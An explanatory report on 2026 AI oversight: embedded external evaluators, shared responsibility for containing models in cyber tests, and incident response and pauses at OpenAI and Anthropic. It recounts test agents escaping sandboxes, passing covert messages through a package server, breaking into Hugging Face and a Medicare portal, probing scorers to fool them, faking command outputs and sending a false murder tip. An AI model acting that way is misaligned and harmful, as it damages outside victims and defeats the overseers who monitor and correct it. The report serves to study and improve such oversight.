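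OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also has protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and setting "cool off" periods, which usually restrict the jobs someone can take after handling confidential information. Such restrictions would address a worry among AI companies, reported by CNA, that evaluators could take secrets to a rival. Another protocol sets a period for responsible disclosure, which normally gives a company time to fix a flaw before outsiders learn about it.

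It is less clear whether the evaluators are paid. METR's policy is to take no money for evaluations, but coverage of the announcement mentions no fee for the other three. Goodfire's role is most like a supplier's, since it will use its own platform to help OpenAI debug models and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

### Did Altman keep his promise?

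Many safety researchers worried that OpenAI's new safety program would not be enough. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial.

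Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) added that, in many cases, OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team. It also cited OpenAI's own footnote acknowledging that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

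OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, described "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

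The access can be deep and still fall short of what Altman promised. Apollo will query unreleased models and study training data, which many employees may never do. But an employee who notices something odd can ask a colleague on another team about it, while Apollo needs permission. This matters most for problems that nobody expected, because OpenAI and Apollo had to agree in advance on what to investigate. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed in October, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mowshowitz also found that the terms did not meet the promise, but he welcomed the pilot because it was voluntary and the assessors were credible.

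### What Anthropic gave METR

Anthropic came closer to its pledge in mid-October, a month before OpenAI announced its agreements. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing what they cover.

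Anthropic's arrangement with METR differs most from OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo in staff interviews. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. OpenAI instead gives Apollo a list of people to interview. METR can also examine Anthropic's practices in general, while Apollo has four claims to check.

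This comparison is between Anthropic's most generous arrangement and more limited ones. METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier would receive less information than METR but could also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish, so they have weaker rights than Apollo has at OpenAI. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access afterwards. It was also in talks with Hugging Face.

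The terms were negotiated. The same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

Google, Meta and xAI promised independent evaluation when they signed the White House Accord in September, but October and November coverage of embedded assessors describes working arrangements only at Anthropic and OpenAI. In other arrangements, METR has worked with companies including Google DeepMind and Meta on pilot risk assessments, and xAI has given METR access to models.

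### Who was responsible for containing the models?

Outside testers often run a developer's model on their own computers, so the tester and the developer are both partly responsible for keeping the model inside the test. Neither did enough in the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026.

Anthropic supplied Claude models without their cyber safeguards, because the safeguards would have stopped testers from measuring what the models could do. The tests ran in a third party's environment, where someone had mistakenly left internet access open, so the models could reach real systems. Anthropic's August account does not name the third party. ITPro reports that it was Irregular, and that Irregular was also the outside tester in incidents involving OpenAI and Meta.

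Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the incidents, since the models had no barrier to break through. But it admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation records after the evaluations had finished. The contractor controlled the internet connection, while Anthropic chose to supply a model without safeguards and could have asked for proof that the environment was sealed.

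The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, which may have led it to doubt that the systems it found were real. In one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic does not say whether its own staff or the contractor wrote the instructions.

OpenAI certainly worked with Irregular, which appears under its old name in OpenAI's 2025 survey answers and tested Astra in 2026. Irregular's part in OpenAI's incident is less clear. According to a headline on ITPro's site, Irregular was the source of "misconfigurations" that led to all three developers' incidents. That does not fit the Hugging Face attack well, because OpenAI disclosed that its models had used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed sandbox. ITPro may mean a different incident, or Irregular may have supplied a test that OpenAI ran on its own computers. Without more detail, the headline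 is not good evidence that a mistake by Irregular caused the Hugging Face attack.

UK AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cyber test, and on 4 August it reported that the model had taken unauthorised actions online. The test could not be run in a sealed environment, so safety depended on noticing when the model went beyond its task and stopping it.

### Anthropic's new rules for partners

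Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models after these incidents. Before resuming them, it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices that Anthropic also follows internally.

Partners should run cyber tests in a hardened sandbox that by default connects only to the model, and they should verify this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the partner to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its task. Before a run, the partner should let the model look for ways out of the sandbox under close human supervision. The partner should also confirm that the task can be solved, because a model is more likely to look for another way to complete a task if it can't be.

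The instructions to the model should state the allowed targets and actions. They should prohibit internet use rather than state that the model has no access, because a set-up mistake could make that statement false. During the run, an automated monitor should check the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model leaves the agreed scope, the monitor should end the exercise and alert a person.

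These rules address the main failures in the July incidents, but partners have to carry out most of the requirements, and Anthropic describes no routine inspection to confirm that they do. A partner that misconfigures its network could also misconfigure its monitor, so the developer needs a way to check both. Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks escape attempts during tests, but it describes using the classifier for its own internal evaluations and training environments.

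### A few evaluators for many developers

Irregular's work for several developers shows one danger of relying on a few outside organisations. If a contractor uses similar environments for all its clients, one faulty setting can affect every client that sends it a model, even if the clients' own security teams have never made a mistake.

METR is in demand for a wider range of work. Between March and early November 2026, it published six reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, reports and systems, and three concerning OpenAI. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, it was also investigating Anthropic's incidents. It then had to place six people at Anthropic and prepare two assessments for OpenAI.

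Based on the staff estimates in the *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Anthropic's pilot takes up about a fifth of METR's staff, and OpenAI's takes up nearly a third of Apollo's. Both evaluators have probably grown since, but at the estimated sizes, neither could send six people to each of the largest developers and still do much else.

Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argued that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. Anthropic had compared METR's role to that of the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that those banks get whole teams of examiners. The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had already faced this problem and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered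 significantly worse than a human researcher's.

At OpenAI, however, access seems to limit outside evaluators more than staffing does. Even with twice as many researchers, Apollo could still interview only people OpenAI had approved. At Anthropic, where METR can see far more, the main limit is more likely to be the number of people available to read it all.

Commercial ties create the clearest conflicts of interest. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A critical report could therefore damage a valuable relationship. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter, described by Tom's Guide, that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers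 they assess. Goodfire raises a similar concern, because an assessor that a developer might buy has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Donations protect METR from some of this pressure, but it still needs developers to give it access, and they choose their own evaluators. METR has published criticism of both Anthropic and OpenAI, reporting flaws in their monitoring systems, but the companies had good reason to want those findings. A report that a company should not release its next model would test the relationship more.

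Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the problem was partly money, because evaluators need someone to pay for their work. Nobody has settled who should pay. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, many times what METR raised in six months. If much of that money goes to assessments, the evaluators with the closest business ties to developers could grow fastest.

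Working for several developers also has advantages. METR could compare companies in its *Frontier Risk Report* because all the participants had trusted it with unpublished information, and an evaluator with several clients is harmed less by losing one. But such an evaluator holds several companies' secrets. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality, and most of its own staff cannot see information at the strictest level. It disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key for using publicly available models in one and probed METR's public systems in the other. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

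## Who responds when a model causes an incident?

When a model breaks into a company's computers during a test, it is running on its developer's computers, so an employee there can switch it off. Security staff usually cannot reach a human attacker. But the developer's employee first has to know that the model is attacking someone, and the victim may know about the attack but not whose model it is. Both organisations therefore have to respond, and each has information that the other needs.

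### Six tasks and their usual owners

The table lists the tasks in rough order, although several overlap in practice. The task owners listed are based mainly on OpenAI's account of how it handled the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, given in the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Task | Usual owner | Where responsibility can be unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Security staff at the developer or the victim | Suspicious activity may be exactly what a hacking test asked for |
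| Contain | The developer's incident responders and the researchers who run the model; the victim's security staff | On-call staff may hesitate to stop another team's test |
| Establish responsibility | Investigators on both sides | The victim may see only stolen passwords and rented servers |
| Notify those affected | The developer's security staff, lawyers and leaders | Someone must decide how much the company needs to know first |
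| Investigate | The developer's staff, outside security firms and sometimes independent evaluators | The developer usually chooses the questions |
| Repair | Engineers for the computers, researchers for the model, and the makers of any faulty software | Someone must decide when testing can restart |

OpenAI concluded that its agents' behaviour did not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it could take specialists from several teams.

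### The warnings before the attack

The attack began with ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and use flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and intended the agents to work separately, without internet access. Instead, they used a shared server for software packages to leave each other messages and get online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of Hugging Face's live systems, using flaws in the company's software and passwords that people had accidentally exposed on the internet.

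OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this behaviour well before then. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym. They found agents using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

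Heavy use by the agents then crashed the server late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day and found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server's software. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

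Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. In July its responders repaired the compromised server, which was reasonable, but they did much less about the agents' tendency to look for another way out. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate the significance of the agents' communication. Someone who studied model behaviour might have, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that such a person had to approve the restart.

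### How OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible

Hugging Face contained the attack first. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, replaced stolen credentials and disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached its data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by agents that were attacking the company's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. While examining files that the agents had stored on an outside service, they found Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so, which Willison (2026) calls his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

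Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of the credentials during its own response. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. Neither company could easily have made this connection alone, because Hugging Face had traces of an intruder while OpenAI had records of agents holding someone else's credentials.

OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and announced the incident on 21 July. Containing the models took longer. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 areas of the server that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the main research model's family, but on 29 July they found one more version still running. A developer may run several copies of a model for different experiments, so responders need an accurate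 list of them to be sure they have stopped them all.

### What METR and Redwood Research could investigate

At least three groups investigated the incident. Hugging Face published its own technical account. OpenAI assembled staff from across the company, who reported to its executives. It also brought in outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike, which checked OpenAI's main findings. The third group, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, describes its work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

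The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but invited them back after they raised questions about the data, and eventually gave them records of most of the relevant activity. The three also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

They had agreed to answer seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had received and whether the models had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, and the quality of the company's investigation and repairs. The public explanation of why staff let the test continue on 27 June therefore comes from OpenAI.

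The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In late July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the models were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's data, but METR and Redwood concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to fool it. This means that hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop them. Many agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the required way, a problem that affects an estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's targets.

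OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The researchers said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their findings.

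One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and for then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. METR also proposed a much broader investigation than the one it got. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes would work. It thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

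METR and Redwood's work at OpenAI was relatively narrow, and they could not investigate whether the behaviour was part of a pattern. That question should be easier to answer at Anthropic. After Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests, the company gave METR an initial eight weeks, records from beyond the period of the incidents, and interviews with employees who could share confidential information.

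### Who can stop the next one?

JFrog worked with OpenAI to reproduce the software flaws and test fixes, while OpenAI rebuilt the affected machines. OpenAI also changed its alignment training, partly to discourage models from exploiting weaknesses in scoring.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the decision that went wrong in June, when responders evidently needed a reason to stop the test. When OpenAI published its report in August, it was still developing an automatic shutdown for alerts that nobody answers.

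OpenAI also plans to set out which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who can pause work, notify outsiders or approve a restart. Its report does not name the people who will hold these powers. It says OpenAI will coordinate notifications "where appropriate", so someone will still have to decide when they are appropriate.

OpenAI claims its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for, and did not say how many false alarms the system produces. Staff also had an alert two weeks before the attack, and another would have prevented it only if someone had then stopped the test.

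### Three incidents and their delays

Notification can take months when the affected organisation has not noticed the breach. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past restrictions on an Australian website for Medicare statistics and read non-public files. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages presented to Australia's parliament, adds that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August.

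On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that, according to the police, Anthropic alerted them on 7 October and told them it had found the incident on 28 September.

| Incident | Date | Developer identified it | Developer told those affected | Time to identify | Time from identifying to telling | Total | Source |
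|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 7–9 days | Same day | 7–9 days | OpenAI |
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 83 days | Information Age; The Straits Times |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days | AFP |

The Medicare intervals use Australian time, in which the access happened early on 19 June. Counting from 18 June to 10 September gives 84 days only because it mixes two time zones.

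The two slower cases took almost the same total time, but the delays came at different stages. Anthropic didn't know what its model had done for nearly nine-tenths of that time. At OpenAI, more than a third of the delay came after its security team had recorded the incident. Better monitoring would have helped in both cases, but only OpenAI could have saved a month just by sending the message sooner.

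The Hugging Face figures look much better partly because Hugging Face had noticed the attack on its own, and partly because of luck. Agents attacking OpenAI's infrastructure triggered the alert on 19 July, and OpenAI says those agents played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. If they had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken longer to find the stolen credentials.

### Why the victim may notice first

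Hugging Face had good reason to treat unfamiliar activity on its systems as an attack, but at OpenAI the same activity was part of a test in which agents were supposed to hack things. An OpenAI responder who saw an agent scanning a network or looking for a password could not tell from that alone whether the agent had gone beyond its task. OpenAI was also watching research tests less closely, because it had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on employees' everyday use of coding agents.

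Victims do not always notice either. Philadelphia's police website marked the false tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. This protected the investigation, but no one learned at the time that an AI system had invented a witness. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic told them about it. Similarly, OpenAI discovered the Medicare access by reviewing its own records, not through an Australian alarm.

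An affected organisation is most likely to notice an incident before the developer does if it has skilled security staff and the model does something conspicuous. If a model reads a few files on an old government website or fills in a public form, the best record may be an unread log held by the developer.

### What it takes to search old logs

A retrospective review needs records that have been kept and can still be linked to each other, which was hard to achieve even for one well-studied incident. The transcripts that METR and Redwood received had no timestamps for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct them, and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. Most of the transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the output of some of their own commands, although every case the researchers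 found was a small experiment.

Reviewers then have to decide which records to read. OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later search for any use of the main message board found 1,196. The first search had found agents that left the expected traces but missed most of the others.

METR and Redwood used AI agents, all copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the transcripts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, and the copies wrote well over a thousand pages of reports. One copy overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved. METR could not rule out that the model had misrepresented some of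 what it read.

Company-wide reviews cover far more material. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that Anthropic found its July incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. OpenAI's search, which uncovered the Medicare incident, covered "billions" of test and training runs. METR and Redwood used about $300 of computing credits per transcript. At that rate, reviewing Anthropic's runs would have cost more than $40 million, and reviewing one billion of OpenAI's would have cost about $300 billion. METR and Redwood studied unusually long transcripts unusually closely, but the comparison shows why a company cannot search everything this way. It needs a cheap first filter, then more capable models to examine what the filter flags, and finally people who can tell a real intrusion from a simulated one.

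A review will miss incidents that its designers didn't think to look for or that lie outside the records they chose. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic's July review covered cybersecurity transcripts. Claude sent the false tip during a different process, which generated example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. That may be why Anthropic found the tip two months after disclosing the other incidents. The tip also involved no break-in, because it was sent through a form that anyone could fill in.

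When a search finds a real incident, someone has to work out who owns the affected website, what the model accessed and whom to call. This work needs security staff and lawyers more than computing power, and it can take a long time if nobody is assigned to it. OpenAI is still searching for other cases and told Australian politicians that its review would go back to November 2025.

### How the developers explained themselves

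Anthropic attributed the false tip to its instructions, which prohibited Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The company said that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". It stopped the process responsible, added a check for future tests and turned off Claude's internet access in internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

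None of this explains why Anthropic took nine days to tell the police after finding the tip. It may have been busy with several incidents at once. Business Standard's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that the company had to notify each government agency involved and prepare a public report, which left out the names of outside organisations because some had asked not to be named. But the police could have checked the tip without waiting for the other cases.

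In a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), the police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay was closer to twelve weeks. The department also wanted safeguards against incidents that affect city systems without the city's knowledge. It had found no sign of unauthorised access to its systems or data. On the day Anthropic published its report, the White House said it would require AI companies to notify those affected by such incidents.

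OpenAI was more apologetic about the Medicare incident. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company's response had not been good enough and that it had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". This suggests OpenAI had waited to understand the incident better. An early notice might have attributed the incident to the wrong model or caused needless alarm about patient records, but it would have let Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, examine its own server during those weeks. Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately and send them regular updates.

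Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and objected to how it had delivered the news. The company had emailed an address that Services Australia gives the public for reporting security flaws. The message said that an OpenAI model had used a "security vulnerability" to read internal files. Staff who check such an inbox expect tips about flaws that someone might exploit, so they could easily have given low priority to news of an intrusion that had already happened.

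The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday, and nobody at the agency saw it until the following afternoon. Security staff began checking the flaw on Monday 14 September. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, the agency reported the matter the next day to the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email.

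The Australian government set up a taskforce to review how it handles incidents involving AI. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the minister responsible for the portal also asked for its data to be moved to a newer, better-protected website. OpenAI could stop its agent from trying again, but only the government could replace the old system that had let it in.

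## How does an urgent threat change who works on safety?

A developer that suddenly needs more safety work done can reassign staff, stop other work, hire, or bring in outsiders. It can also reduce the urgent work by pausing the activity that creates the danger. The speeds in the table are rough estimates based partly on events in 2026.

| Method | Speed | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary reassignment | Days to weeks | Late products and research | New arrivals need help from specialists who are already busy |
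| Stopping other work | As soon as managers agree | Lost features and sales | The people it frees may have the wrong skills |
| Hiring | Months | Permanent salaries | New staff arrive too late for the immediate danger |
| Outside help | About a week for an urgent investigation | Fees, and staff time to supervise access | Outsiders see only what the developer shows them |
| Pausing the risky activity | Minutes to hours | Later models | A pause repairs nothing unless staff use the time well |

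The estimate for outside help comes from the Hugging Face attack. Researchers from METR and Redwood first visited OpenAI eight days after the company announced that its models were responsible. Developers usually combine several methods, because engineers can only move to security if someone lets them stop their current projects.

### Anthropic moves 150 engineers

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences. The effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic says it did this because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, employees were using autonomous agents on a scale that older access controls could not handle, and new infrastructure was appearing too quickly for a security operation of fixed size to keep up.

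Roughly 150 product engineers, about 5% of a workforce of around 3,000, moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left pretraining (the initial stage of training a model) or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features.

Much of the work suited people who build products, because an engineer who wrote an internal service already knows what will break if it changes. The effort reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to model weights or customer data, made internal services verify each other's identity, and retired old shared systems.

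Each team had exit criteria, the conditions it had to meet before returning to its usual work. Anthropic calls them strict but does not list them, and says most teams had met them by early summer. Unlike a fixed end date, exit criteria don't let a team leave with its repairs half finished. They also give the team's usual manager a reason to help it finish. But a team in a hurry to leave may only barely meet the criteria, so someone else needs to check the work.

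If all 150 engineers stayed for two to three months, they gave Anthropic as much labour as a permanent team of 25 to 38 people would provide in a year. The effort seems to have taken resources from longer-term security work, including the "moonshot" research that Anthropic postponed in May.

All this began almost four months before Anthropic disclosed, on 30 July, that its models had gained access to outside systems, though news coverage can suggest that it came afterwards. On 31 August, CNA mentioned the 150 engineers in an article about Anthropic's response to the incidents without saying that they had moved in April. The confusion is understandable, because Anthropic had described both the move and the incidents in the same post.

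Extra engineers can only fix the systems that someone has thought to include in the work. Anthropic had already reassigned a large number of people to security before the incidents happened, but few of them were looking at the area where the incidents occurred. The company acknowledges that the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

### A month without new training environments

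By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were producing training environments faster than the company could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide whether each warning was correct, and faults were appearing faster than people could deal with them.

In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that didn't mention one. The company also found that some runs had accidentally trained on a model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

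In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. The freeze kept new environments out of the review queue and gave environment builders time to test and repair the existing ones. Meanwhile, the teams responsible for environment quality and monitoring rebuilt the software that all the environments shared. Every repaired environment had to pass a new review before another training run could use it.

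Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its production environments during the freeze. Some had rewards that a model could earn by cheating, while others had broken tasks or faulty settings. The company put them back into use only after they were fixed.

This arrangement combined the owners' knowledge of their environments with a separate check, though Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings.

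Anthropic suspects that its investment in this work prevented more severe incidents. Its experiment with 80 flawed environments supports the idea that such environments can make a model dangerous, but the experiment cannot show how much difference the freeze made, because nobody knows how many faults remained afterwards.

The shortage of reviewers returned in the summer. After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed human review, and others needed an improved classifier.

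### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI wrote in August that it had also "redirected staff to work on security, safety, and alignment", but it did not say how many people it moved or which teams they left. It described its pauses in more detail.

Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then considered each workload separately. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

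The two-week training pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Work on customer products and smaller training runs continued, so many employees probably noticed little change.

The pause interrupted some safety research too, because researchers cannot study a model's behaviour without running it. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment workloads to its more secure environments first, which suggests that some of this research had been on hold. A developer that stops everything may leave its alignment researchers with less to do when it most needs their results.

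In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. This time it used teams of AI agents to attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and badly configured services, which let them escape their sandboxes and reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of these tests and the repairs that followed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI barred internet access when training restarted on 1 October.

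| Question | Pause announced in August | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted it? | The Hugging Face attack and signs that Astra might reach the Critical level | A research model's access to the internet |
| What stopped? | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most advanced models |
| How long did it last? | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | 11 days |
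| What changed before the restart? | Isolation, monitoring and alignment requirements | Software flaws, network restrictions, and monitoring and shutdown systems |
| Source | OpenAI; OpenAI | The Tribune |

The September escape came within about a month of OpenAI restarting its largest run, so the first round of repairs had left at least one gap. Both pauses probably gave staff time they would not otherwise have had. But the second pause shows why a developer should attack its repaired systems before restarting, not just confirm that engineers have finished the list of repairs.

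The safeguards still cost money after training resumes. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, the company also says that pausing hurt its competitive position and that it did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards.

### Who can approve a restart?

OpenAI doesn't name the person or committee that approved each restart in its August accounts. The best clue is its *Preparedness Framework*, under which the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide, while a board committee oversees them, as with Astra's launch.

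Forlini reports that OpenAI's framework committed the company to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level. The framework itself requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risks during development, which leaves more room for judgement. Building those safeguards may require a pause, but leaders still have to decide when the safeguards are sufficient.

In September OpenAI proposed making that decision more formally, by having staff prepare a safety case for training a new model. Safety-critical industries already used such cases to argue that a system was safe enough to deploy, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). OpenAI's proposal extends the idea to a model that is still in training.

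Suppose staff want to start a large training run. They might argue that the model cannot reach the internet and support this with records of other models trying and failing to escape. The argument could depend on a monitor staying on. If the monitor failed halfway through the run, the argument would no longer hold, and staff would have to stop the run or make it safe another way.

A safety case also brings in people who were not involved before, to write the argument, look for holes in it, and monitor whether its conditions still hold. Zvi Mowshowitz, who discusses the proposal in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure it would be enough but thought implementing it fully would be far better than current practice.

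By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting decisions, which does not guarantee that the group will examine every restart.

OpenAI has used a narrower test for returning a model to service. Before redeploying a model designed for long tasks, it replayed a small set of internal situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new monitoring. The monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low in severity. A replay gives staff a clear result to argue about, but it cannot cover kinds of misbehaviour they have not yet seen.

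### Does emergency staffing last?

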